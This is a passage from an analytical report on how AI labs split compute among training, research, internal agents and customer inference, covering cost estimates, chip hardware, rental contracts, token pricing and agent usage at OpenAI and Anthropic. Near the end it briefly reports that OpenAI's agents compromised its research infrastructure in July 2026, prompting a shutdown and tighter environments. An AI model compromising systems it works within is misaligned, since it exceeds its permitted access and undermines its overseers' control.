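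To get these shares, Denain and Wu compared a year of research spending with the models that each company released in a year starting one quarter later, since a company pays for a model some months before it appears. They estimated the operations each model took and converted them to dollars:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu combined their pre-training utilisation of 15% to 35% with a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The same run costs almost five times as much at the lowest utilisation and highest price as at the highest utilisation and lowest price, so the shares are rough estimates.

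| Company | Research compute over 12 months | Final runs' share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on Hailuo, its family of video models, whose training compute Denain and Wu had to estimate within a tenfold range. Without Hailuo, the share falls to 12.2%, but this is too low because they could not also remove Hailuo's experiments from the research total. Two of Epoch's figures also conflict. Its spending breakdown puts MiniMax's research compute at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, while Denain and Wu use $141 million for those months plus the previous quarter. If the nine-month figure is right, the yearly total was higher and final runs took less than 22.6% of it.

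Z.ai's share is uncertain for a different reason. Its spending on research compute grew so fast that matching it to models released a month or two earlier or later could change the result considerably. Epoch's two figures for the company imply that this spending rose from about $33 million in the second half of 2024 to $183 million in the first half of 2025. Z.ai's total also covers only the computing services it bought from others, so any research on its own machines would make the true share lower than 12.3%.

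At all three companies, final runs probably account for a larger share of research FLOP than of spending on research compute. Experiments use chips less efficiently because jobs fail and chips sit idle between runs. If OpenAI's final runs achieved twice the utilisation of its other research, they used about 18% of its research FLOP and 9.6% of its spending on research compute.

A rival that knew which ideas work might need to spend closer to OpenAI's $500 million than to its $5 billion. Denain and Wu therefore reasoned that companies behind the frontier would devote a larger share of their research compute to final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Z.ai, whose share is close to OpenAI's, doesn't clearly fit. The estimates cover only three companies and have wide margins of error, so they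 can't settle the matter, and Denain and Wu don't claim that they do.

### Anthropic's snapshot and its internal agents

Anthropic published a different kind of figure on 17 September 2026, as part of its proposal for measuring the pace of AI development. Wheatley reports that the company called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" and said it could therefore become important in any agreement to slow down. Anthropic also said it would expect its numbers to change if the leading developers made such an agreement.

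The snapshot covers one week, 13 to 20 July. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work used about 6% of the compute for AI research and development, and research driven by AI used about 12%. If research takes two thirds of Anthropic's total compute, these shares come to about 4% and 8% of the total, or roughly $400 million and $800 million a quarter at the third quarter's rate of spending. A single week is a small sample, since the start or end of one large training run could change both percentages.

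The 12% is the best available clue to how much inference a lab's own agents use, which company accounts don't show separately because labs book it as research. If all of that 12% of research compute was inference, and serving took a third of Anthropic's compute, the two together made up about 41% of the company's total. Rollouts, evaluations and synthetic data generation would add to that.

The 12% may not all have been inference. An agent that designs an experiment may also launch it, and the experiment may be an ordinary training run. In the records that Dean and Larsen propose, each research job would link to the agent that started it, and each agent's entry would link to the jobs it launched. An auditor could then count the agent's own reasoning separately from the training it launched. They illustrate the format with invented figures for a company that uses 19% of its compute to serve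 customers and 64% for research on capabilities.

Claude led 26% of research and development work in August, while AI-driven work used only 12% of research compute in July. The two figures measure different things a few weeks apart, but they would be consistent with agents doing many small jobs while people still direct the experiments that need the most chips.

### The claim that two thirds of AI compute is inference

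In November 2025, the consultancy Deloitte predicted that inference would take about two thirds of all AI compute in 2026, up from half in 2025 and a third in 2023. The common claim that inference now takes two thirds comes from this forecast. People who repeat it often treat it as a measurement, and sometimes apply it to the labs instead of the whole industry.

Deloitte's figure covers all AI computing, most of which happens outside the leading labs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five largest developers together probably used less than half. Other users include companies that rank posts, choose advertisements or run other people's models, and many of them train very little.

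These figures are easy to reconcile. Suppose the five developers use 45% of the world's AI compute and devote half of it to serving. Inference would then take two thirds of the world total if everyone else used about 80% of their compute for it, which is quite possible. Anthropic has around two thirds of OpenAI's capacity, so it has perhaps 7% to 10% of the world total. A fall in its serving share from 40% to 33% would lower the industry's inference share by less than one percentage point.

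The definition of "training" causes as much confusion as the choice of companies. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $2 billion on serving, $500 million on final training runs and $4.5 billion on other research. Inference therefore took 80% of its compute spending if training means only final runs, but 29% if it includes all research. An industry estimate that does not define training could be based on either definition.

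OpenAI's rise from 29% to about 50% resembles the trend that Deloitte described, but Anthropic's accounts do not. Anthropic could still be using two thirds of its compute for inference if inference done for research is included. With serving at a third of the total, rollouts, agents, evaluations and synthetic data would have to make up half of its research compute. Agents account for at most 12 percentage points of that half, so whether Anthropic reaches two thirds depends mainly on how much reinforcement learning it does.

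## Chips and contracts: what labs buy for inference

A lab's orders for chips and data centres show what it expects to need in a year or more, whereas its accounts show how it used its chips last quarter. The orders are evidence that the lab is planning for inference in particular only if the hardware suits inference better than training, which depends on what limits a chip's speed in each.

### Reading, writing and keeping the text

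When a model writes an answer (decode), the chip spends most of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory. During training, and when the model reads a customer's prompt (prefill), the chip uses each parameter it fetches for thousands of tokens at once, so its arithmetic speed is the limit.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the times for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes and the rack's memory delivers 576 terabytes a second, so fetching all of them takes about 0.87 milliseconds. If 100 users each send 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back, the rack needs roughly:

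| Stage | Time for arithmetic | Time for moving data |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompts | 100 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |
| Writing the answers | 30 to 50 milliseconds | 918 milliseconds |

Writing a token therefore takes over 70 times as long as reading one. Real systems are slower. Epoch AI fitted its formulas to 111 test runs and found that Nvidia's chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed.

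Arithmetic units stand idle while the model writes, and a provider can use them to read the next group of prompts. As the batch grows, arithmetic capacity eventually becomes the limit. On this rack, that happens at about 870 simultaneous users, or at only 130 if the prompts are 25,000 tokens long.

Agents need less arithmetic than their very long prompts might suggest, because the chip seldom has to process a whole prompt afresh. Each step adds a little text to a long session, and the chip can keep the intermediate results for all the earlier text in a cache. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a benchmark built for SemiAnalysis from 393 of the firm's own coding sessions with Claude. In the benchmark's runs with one DeepSeek model, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output. A server with enough memory can take more than 95% of such input from the cache.

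The limit then becomes how many sessions fit in memory. By Epoch AI's figures, Kimi K2.6 stores about 35 kilobytes per token, so a 128,000-token session needs 4.5 gigabytes. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory. The model's parameters take up 500, which leaves room for 31 sessions, or about four per chip. A rack of 72 GB300s, a later Nvidia chip, has room for about 4,500, or 63 per chip. Each GB300 has only 3.6 times as much memory as an H100 but holds 16 times as many sessions, because the parameters fill most of the H100 server.

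Quilici and colleagues measured how much of the input was available in a server's fast memory as that memory filled up. A server with Nvidia's B300 chips had 91% of the input there while running 384 sessions at once. One with B200s, which have two thirds as much memory, had only 73% with about half as many sessions, and fetched much of the rest from slower memory.

Cheap storage can sometimes replace expensive chips. *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) describes a test in which the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius ran recorded coding sessions on an eight-chip server. Without extra storage, 60% of the server's prompt reading repeated earlier work. Adding shared storage for the cache raised its output 3.7 times. WEKA sells this kind of storage and presumably chose a favourable case, but the repeated work wastes computing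 power for anyone who serves agents.

### Inference capacity grows faster than arithmetic speed

Analysts usually measure the labs' chip fleets by arithmetic speed, as with H100-equivalents. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) proposed an alternative for Epoch AI, the Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and the links between chips, and compares chips on a fixed set of tasks. On this index, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for agentic work, although it performs only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second. Linking 72 GB300s instead of eight accounts for a factor of about 1.9 in the capacity difference.

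Nine days later, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applied the index to chip sales. Capacity for agentic inference had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown only 2.6-fold.

Two types of chip are enough to reproduce this pattern. If a fleet of 100 H100s and 25 GB300s adds 104 more GB300s, its capacity in 8-bit operations grows from 162.5 H100-equivalents to 422.5, a factor of 2.6. Its capacity for agentic inference grows from that of 725 H100s to that of 3,325, a factor of 4.6. The real fleet contains many more types of chip, but the cause is similar, because buyers are adding chips that improved much more at inference than at arithmetic.

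Other tests show similar results, though they measure different things. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, replays the work of real coding agents and counts how many agents a system can support per megawatt at an acceptable speed. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, reports that the GB300 did about 20 times better on that benchmark than Nvidia's previous generation. Quilici and colleagues found that the B300 produced 12 times as much output per dollar as the H100 on one Alibaba model. The next generation seems likely to widen the gap. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports that Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system trains models up to twice as fast as its predecessor and does over ten times as much agentic inference per watt. Both figures come from Nvidia's own submissions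 to an industry benchmark, and they aren't strictly comparable because only the second is per watt.

All such ratios depend on how quickly customers want their answers. According to Nexithon Technologies, a Vera Rubin system handling 1,536 requests at once generated almost 49,000 tokens a second, but each user got only 32 a second and some waited more than nine seconds for the first. With five requests, each user got 161 tokens a second, but the total fell to about 800. The same type of system can therefore generate about sixty times as many tokens a second for rollouts, which no user is waiting for, as for customers who want fast answers.

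The index also affects which chips a lab should use for inference and which for research. In the starting fleet above, the GB300s provide 38% of the FLOP and 86% of the capacity for agentic inference. A lab that serves customers on the GB300s and does its research on the H100s gets most of the possible inference while keeping 62% of its FLOP for research. If it did the reverse, customers would have 14% of the inference capacity and research would have 38% of the FLOP. Labs can't fully divide their chips this way, because a large pre-training run also benefits from new chips with fast links. Even so, serving can grow a lot without taking much from research. Newer hardware may also explain part of the fall in Anthropic's serving cost per dollar of revenue in early 2026.

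### Chips designed for inference

The clearest example of a lab investing in inference is Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, which OpenAI (2026) and the chip company Broadcom announced in June. OpenAI published test results in August in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). On three open-weight models, the chip produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per watt as Nvidia's GB200 or GB300 at full load, and finished requests 1.7 to 3.6 times faster.

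OpenAI ran these tests itself, on SemiAnalysis's public benchmark. SemiAnalysis reports that Jalapeño beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip SemiAnalysis had been able to test, which is impressive for a first attempt. Jalapeño's advantage is in output per watt. It is rated at 700 watts, half the GB300's 1,400, but by OpenAI's figures for Kimi K2.5, a single Jalapeño generated about 23% fewer tokens than a single GB300. It therefore suits a company short of electricity better than one short of chips. The tests used prompts of about 8,000 tokens, so they are weak evidence of performance in long agent sessions, and they did not include Nvidia's Vera Rubin.

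Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not design the chip for training and remains highly dependent on Nvidia. OpenAI expected only a limited number of Jalapeño systems in 2026, with more in 2027, and plans eventually to install gigawatts of them. Its whole fleet drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so this is a substantial commitment to inference. Some of that inference may not serve customers, because the chips could also generate training rollouts or run OpenAI's own agents.

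In December 2025 Nvidia absorbed the chip start-up Groq in what Peake, in *AI Chip Architectures*, calls a $20 billion "acquihire", a deal made largely to obtain a company's staff. Groq's chip keeps its data in memory built into the chip, which delivers about 150 terabytes a second, according to *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI*. That is more than 15 times as fast as a B200's memory, so the chip can generate tokens quickly. But this kind of memory is expensive and holds little, as Huxiu's *AI推理芯片市场碎片化* (2026) explains, and Nvidia intends to pair Groq's chips with its own, which have enough memory for long sessions. By August 2026 Nvidia had a rack of the new chips in production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

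Nvidia sells chips and doesn't run a leading lab, so the deal mainly shows what it expects labs to buy. Some evidence supports that expectation. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes OpenAI and other labs evaluating very fast inference chips from Groq and Cerebras for uses such as live voice conversation. Cerebras already serves some of OpenAI's customers.

Google has gone furthest in separating training from inference. Its own chips, called TPUs, come in two versions in the eighth generation, the 8t for training and the 8i for inference. The two may differ less than their names suggest, since Huxiu lists the 8i with 288 gigabytes of memory and 8.6 terabytes a second of bandwidth, close to the figures for Nvidia's general-purpose GB300. Broadcom, which makes TPUs for Google, shipped about 800,000 in its third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The share of 8i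 chips in future shipments would be one of the best public clues to how Google plans to divide its compute, although some TPUs go to outside customers such as Anthropic.

Despite its name, Amazon's Trainium chip is also used for inference, so it is almost impossible to tell from an order whether the buyer plans to train models or serve them. Anthropic runs Claude on more than a million Trainium chips, according to Peake. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) reports that in SemiAnalysis's tests, both Trainium3 and Google's TPUs matched and sometimes beat Nvidia's GB300 on the cost of generating tokens. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reports that Trainium3 came out 4% ahead on one agent test and delivered up to 2.28 times as much performance per dollar in some conditions. The GB300, however, began its answers sooner.

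### Renting by the month and committing for years

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent capacity at Colossus, a group of data centres that xAI built to train Grok and SpaceX now owns. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either company can leave with 90 days' notice, according to techyes' *Spacex anthropic ipo ai capacity deal colossus* (2026). The first site has more than 300 megawatts of capacity and 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to IDC (2026), and Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic* reports that the deal was later extended to the second.

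The rent comes to about $45 billion over three years, but because of the exit clause, Anthropic is only bound to pay for the next three months, or $3.75 billion. SpaceX could also take the chips back with the same notice, for instance to train a new version of Grok, so Anthropic would be taking a risk if it relied on Colossus for customers it had promised to serve for years.

Anthropic's $5 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 gave it similar freedom at a higher price. Short-term capacity suits a sudden rise in customer demand or a burst of experiments, since a lab can give it up when cheaper chips arrive.

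Most of the money is in longer deals. The Information reported the total for Anthropic's in *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. That sum would last 13 years at the third quarter's rate of spending, close to $40 billion a year, but only a little over two years if spending keeps growing fourfold a year. So a commitment this large makes sense only if Anthropic expects several more years of very fast growth, and it would be a heavy burden if growth stopped.

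OpenAI's planned spending has also grown. In February 2026 it told investors that its compute costs could approach $600 billion by 2030, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Compute Spend Could Hit $600 Billion by 2030*. By July the projection had risen to about $750 billion because of new agreements with cloud providers, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s planned cloud spending hits $750 billion as computing efforts ramp up* (2026). The same report describes the spending as a source of tension between Sam Altman and OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar. These figures are projections, which are easier to change than contracts, and the two companies' totals cannot be compared directly.

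These long-term deals fix how much compute a lab will have but mostly leave open how the lab will use it. A lab that orders a million TPUs or Nvidia chips could equally use two thirds of them to train models or two thirds to serve customers. The size of these orders is therefore weak evidence of a shift to inference, though news coverage often cites it as evidence of one.

### How easily a lab can move its capacity

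The practical differences are between types of capacity:

| Capacity | Pre-training | Rollouts and internal agents | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chips that the lab controls | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inference chips such as Jalapeño | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chips that a cloud partner uses for its own customers | No | No | Yes |

Colossus is a rare public example of a cluster moving from training to serving. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, planned to start "ramping up Claude inference on Colossus" within days, according to Techopedia, but SpaceX's reduced fee for May and June suggests that the full move took weeks. Anthropic was also renting from a new provider at an unfamiliar site, so a lab that already runs its own software on a cluster can probably switch it faster.

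Moving computing power from inference to training is harder than the reverse, because a lab that serves its models from many smaller sites can't easily combine them for a large pre-training run. The lab can still run rollouts or evaluations at those sites, which would free better-connected chips for training.

Writing new software also delays the use of specialised chips. Each new family of models needs its own low-level programs to run well on Jalapeño. OpenAI's engineers, with help from its coding agents, took up to two months to get good performance from three models they had not originally planned for. That is quick for chip development but slow compared with moving a model between two clusters of Nvidia chips.

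If a lab has 100 chips, of which 70 are general, 20 are for inference only and 10 belong to a partner, it can use at most 70 for pre-training and experiments that train models. The other 30 must run inference, and at least 10 of those always serve customers. This restricts the lab only if it wants to use less than 30% of its chips for inference. OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers in 2025, and Anthropic up to a third in early 2026, not counting any rollouts. For now, then, specialised chips probably reflect how labs have already decided to divide their compute and do little to change it. That could change if OpenAI installs several gigawatts of Jalapeño and then finds a reason to return to much larger pre-training runs.

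### Scarce chips and falling rents

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40% of all AI computing power at the end of 2025, could generate 20 billion tokens a second if they all ran Kimi K2.6 with short prompts. With 128,000-token prompts, they could generate only 500 million. Epoch AI estimated demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, growing about tenfold a year, while supply was growing 3.4-fold. At those rates, a fivefold surplus would disappear in about a year and a half, and there may already have been no surplus for long agent sessions.

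The estimate of demand is rough because it relies on figures such as Google's total traffic and the token budgets of engineers at Apple and Meta, and much of that traffic goes to models far smaller than Kimi. But the difference in growth rates is large. Even the 4.6-fold growth that Li found in November, by a measure more favourable to new chips, is less than half the growth in demand that Epoch AI assumed.

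Anthropic's premium for short-term capacity and its deal with SpaceX, a direct competitor, are both consistent with a shortage of computing power. SpaceX seems to have done well from the deal. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* cites a building cost of $2.7 million per megawatt for part of the second Colossus site and suggests that SpaceX could recover its investment in under a month. That estimate is too optimistic, because the building cost almost certainly excludes the chips. At the first site's density of over 700 chips per megawatt, $2.7 million would be less than $4,000 per chip.

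In July 2026 the cloud company Vultr listed Nvidia's B200 at $3.50 an hour and AMD's competing MI355X at $2.59, according to Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA B200* (2026). Large customers negotiate their own terms, and prices from a single day can't show a trend.

Rents can fall if the supply of chips grows faster than demand, and the effect on labs would vary greatly with their contracts. If the market price dropped by 30%, Anthropic could use its 90-day clause to ask SpaceX for a lower rent or leave. A lab with a fixed commitment of $10 billion a year would keep paying that amount for capacity that a new rival could rent for $7 billion.

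Lower chip rental prices would also shift compute towards research, because a lab with more chips than its customers need gives up little by using the spare ones for experiments. Chip prices may therefore explain part of any change in the share of compute that labs use for research over the next few years, whatever the labs believe about the merits of training and inference.

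## Observed use: customers and researchers sharing the same chips

A lab can't add chips within days. When customers want more inference than it can supply, it has to refuse some requests, charge more, use less compute on each answer or take chips from its researchers. Usage limits and prices are public, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published some figures on how much their own researchers use AI agents.

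### Limits, tiers and staged releases

Anthropic ran short of capacity in spring 2026 and capped use during peak hours. OpenAI responded by saying it would double its own limits, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars*. OpenAI had spent more heavily on compute, which probably made the offer possible. Amodei had signalled that he would rather lose some customers for a while than buy too much capacity. A source told Axios that Anthropic also schedules its researchers' training runs around peak hours to reduce costs.

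At a developer conference in May, Amodei blamed the shortage on unexpectedly fast growth. Anthropic had planned to grow tenfold in 2026 but was growing at a rate that could make it 80 times as big, according to a New York Times report quoted in Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI-RTZ* (2026). At the same conference, Anthropic raised usage limits for some subscribers to Claude Code, its coding agent, and announced a deal with SpaceX, a rival, for the Colossus data centre, which helped relieve the shortage. Parekh notes that SpaceX had chips to spare because it had reportedly been using only 11% of Colossus's arithmetic capacity, compared with over 40% at other labs.

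By autumn the labs were competing on price. Anthropic charged 20% less per token for Claude Fable 5.2 than for its predecessor. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) points out in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* that on 17 November OpenAI cut the price of its top model by 20% to the same level, $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI adds in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the new models write fewer tokens, "so you can get more done within your usage limits". On 18 November Google released Gemini 4 Neon at $3 and $15. If customers were already using all of a lab's chips, a price cut would only reduce its revenue. The cuts therefore suggest that capacity had grown or that each answer needed less of it, though the labs may also have cut prices for fear of losing customers.

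Higher prices also limit use of the most expensive models. GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's model for everyday work, costs a quarter as much per token as GPT-6.2 Astra, so customers have a reason to keep Astra for hard problems. Customers on flat monthly subscriptions have no such reason, and their agents can use far more computing power than the subscription covers. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes a programmer whose 100 agents cost about $13,000 each in one month, or $3,000 each in an optimised setup. A provider that sold such use for a flat fee would have to limit it or lose money.

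Labs can also reduce the compute per answer by routing easy requests to a cheaper model. At the September prices given below, a service that sent 80% of its tasks to GPT-6.1 Sol and the rest to GPT-6 Astra would pay an average of $1.23 per task, compared with $3.26 if it sent them all to Astra. Routing is harder to observe than a cap, because a customer may not know which model answered. Labs can also switch models for reasons other than saving compute. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 in June with the less expensive Opus 4.8 as a fallback, and a lab might use a fallback either for safety or to save chips.

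Staged releases are similarly ambiguous. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) report that Google first offered two of its autumn models only to selected users. This limits demand, but Google also halved the price for those users, which a company mainly trying to save chips would be unlikely to do. Google may have wanted to test the models on a small group first.

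### Why a cheaper model can cost more to use

The price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though the drop varied widely by task, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025). Prices were still falling fast in 2026. The figures below, all from September, show the average cost per task in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks, with each model at its highest effort setting and standard price.

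| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53 | $7.63 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | $3.98 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | $3.26 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52 | $0.72 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 48 | $1.05 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47 | $1.99 |

GPT-6.1 Sol came out less than three weeks after Artificial Analysis published its results for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that the new model scored one point lower than Astra at 22% of the cost.

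Spending on a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens. If the price falls tenfold while the model reads and writes 30 times as much, spending triples. Customers also tend to move to newer models instead of paying less for last year's ability. In a chart from summer 2026 that Willison describes, DeepSeek's V4 Flash scored 50 for about $0.028 a task, while the models that beat it cost between $0.40 and $3, at least 14 times as much. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* reports that this model, from Google's smaller and cheaper line, cost more to run on the index than the older flagship, Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all raised token prices on newer models.

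Effort settings let customers choose how long a model reasons. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), GPT-6 Astra cost $0.82 per task at low effort and $3.26 at maximum effort. At maximum effort it wrote 27,000 tokens per task, which cost $1.35 at $50 per million tokens. The other $1.91 paid mostly for text the model read, much of it probably its own earlier work. Gemini 4 Argon wrote 62,000 tokens per task and Claude Fable 5.1 wrote 78,000.

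Willison asks every new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and his results show how a price cut and a higher bill can go together:

| Effort setting | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| High | 18.4 cents | 11.6 cents |
| Extra high | 33.9 cents | 17.7 cents |
| Maximum | 63.2 cents | 88.7 cents |

The request is a single line, so nearly all of the cost is for output. The newer model's tokens were 20% cheaper than the older one's. At high effort, the newer model wrote about 2,900 tokens, some 800 fewer than the older one, and its drawing cost 37% less. At maximum effort, it wrote about 22,000 tokens, compared with 12,600 for the older model, and its drawing cost 40% more. These are single drawings, and another attempt might give different numbers.

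Gemini 4 Neon was the cheapest of the leading models for coding in November. According to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), it cost $6.86 per task as a coding agent, compared with $12.61 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $15.47 for Claude Fable 5.2. All three scored within a point of one another. On the broader Intelligence Index, Neon cost $6.44 per task and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon cost $7.76. Neon took about 21 minutes per task and wrote about 110 tokens a second, so it could have written up to 139,000 tokens per task. The November costs can't be compared with the September ones because the tests had evidently changed. GPT-6 Astra scored 53 in September but 57 in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

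These comparisons measure what customers pay, which does not always reflect how many chips a lab uses. Neon generated about 15% more tokens than Carbon and was cheaper only because Google charged 25% less per token. Google may have produced those tokens with fewer chips, or it may have accepted a lower margin.

### Agent use inside OpenAI

A lab's researchers use the same models as its customers without paying customer prices. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reported that by mid-August the company's median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day through coding agents, valued at the list prices outside developers pay. A researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. For every eight-hour day a person in the research organisation worked, agents ran for 3.1 such days. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people had worked.

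On 5 October Epoch AI published Edelman and Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. They used breakpoint fits, which allow the growth rate to change partway through the data, so the monthly doubling describes only the most recent stretch. OpenAI's chart for the median researcher, as Willison (2026) describes it, starts near zero in February and reaches about $50 a day in April and $150 in June. It stays almost flat into July, then climbs to about $600 by late August. The rise since April is twelvefold in four to five months, or a doubling every five or six weeks, but much of it came in a single jump.

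List prices may have exaggerated the jump. Willison guesses that it began when employees got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra, whose tokens cost 2.5 times as much as those of GPT-5.6 Sol. If he is right and OpenAI valued the tokens at that price, the daily figure for a researcher who switched models and used the same number of tokens would have risen from $160 to $400. Only the rise from $400 to $600 would then reflect heavier use.

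Token counts avoid this problem, and they also grew fast. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) reports that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, which is again a doubling every five or six weeks. The median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many. The growth in use was therefore real, at least until June, though a token from a large model takes more compute than one from a small model.

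List prices also overstate what the tokens cost OpenAI. If its prices are three to five times its compute costs, as Dylan Patel's figures imply for Anthropic at its best, $600 of use at list prices costs OpenAI $120 to $200. When customers are waiting for capacity, however, the list price is closer to what OpenAI gives up, because it could have sold the same tokens.

Even at list prices, researchers' use was a small part of OpenAI's compute in August. The top tenth of researchers each used at least $7,000 a day and the next four tenths at least $600, so the average was at least $940, or about $0.9 million a day for every 1,000 researchers. OpenAI's expected compute spending of $50 billion in 2026 is about $137 million a day. The true average could be several times higher, since some people probably use far more than $7,000, but each 1,000 researchers would still account for a few percent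 of that spending. A few more months of monthly doubling would make their use a large part of OpenAI's compute, so the doubling can't continue for long. Another year of it would multiply use by 4,096.

Agents also increase the demand for other research compute. OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025. The company says the increase correlates with greater use of its coding agent, but that its supply of compute also grew.

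### How much research Claude leads

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, according to a measure of who directs the work that the company published in September 2026. Claude was writing a much larger share of Anthropic's code, 80% according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The 26% is the better measure of delegation because people can still choose the problem and judge the result when a model writes nearly all of the code.

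Code is also a poor measure of research output. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR writes that they did not necessarily do eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. If coding took half of a researcher's time and became eight times faster, the same work would still take 56% as long.

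Claude will probably lead a larger share of the work, and AI-driven work will probably then use more than the 12% of research compute it used in July. In an Anthropic experiment described by The Next Web, Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choices matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic also reports that models reproduced about 20% of the published papers in one benchmark in 2024 and solved nearly all of the benchmark fifteen months later.

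### Four days on one mathematics problem

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 is the best-documented case of a lab using a large amount of inference for a single research goal. The problem is to determine whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI proved that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

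OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on 1 September the company started several groups of agents on different famous problems. About 100 agents working for 50 hours solved a related question about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution as a starting point. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a version of the proof that a computer can verify.

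The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion on all the problems together. The Navier–Stokes rate was about 410,000 tokens a second, or 41 for each of 10,000 agents. Willison calculates that 300 billion output tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, which puts the Navier–Stokes share at $6.5 million. His calculation leaves out the tokens the agents read, and the internal model may cost more or less to run than Astra. OpenAI executives gave the cost as "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

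At its 2026 rate, OpenAI spends about $500 million on compute every 88 hours. The Navier–Stokes run therefore probably used around 1% of the company's compute while it lasted, and the share would still be small if this estimate were off by a factor of three. OpenAI didn't need to take much compute from customers for a project of this size, but it had to find the chips quickly because it began on the day it heard rumours that others had solved two such problems. The company could evidently redirect thousands of agents within days when a result seemed important enough.

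### Who gives way when chips are short

OpenAI's restrictions in the summer of 2026 provide a rare view of chips moving between uses. The company temporarily shut down a service it used for training on 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 7 August it restricted work on the Astra model to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the loss.

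These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in these workloads, and that the total number of chips in use fell by only about 2%, so nearly all the freed chips stayed in research. This fits the account of research teams with fixed budgets and long queues of experiments, but it covers only one week and one kind of research. It doesn't show what OpenAI would have done if customer demand had jumped that week.

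Anthropic faced that choice in the first half of 2026, when it capped some customers' use while spending more than $4.5 billion on research compute and less than $3 billion on serving. Moving a tenth of the research compute to customers would have increased serving capacity by over 15%. On these figures, Anthropic appears to have protected research by limiting some customers' use, which fits Amodei's stated willingness to lose some customers for a while.

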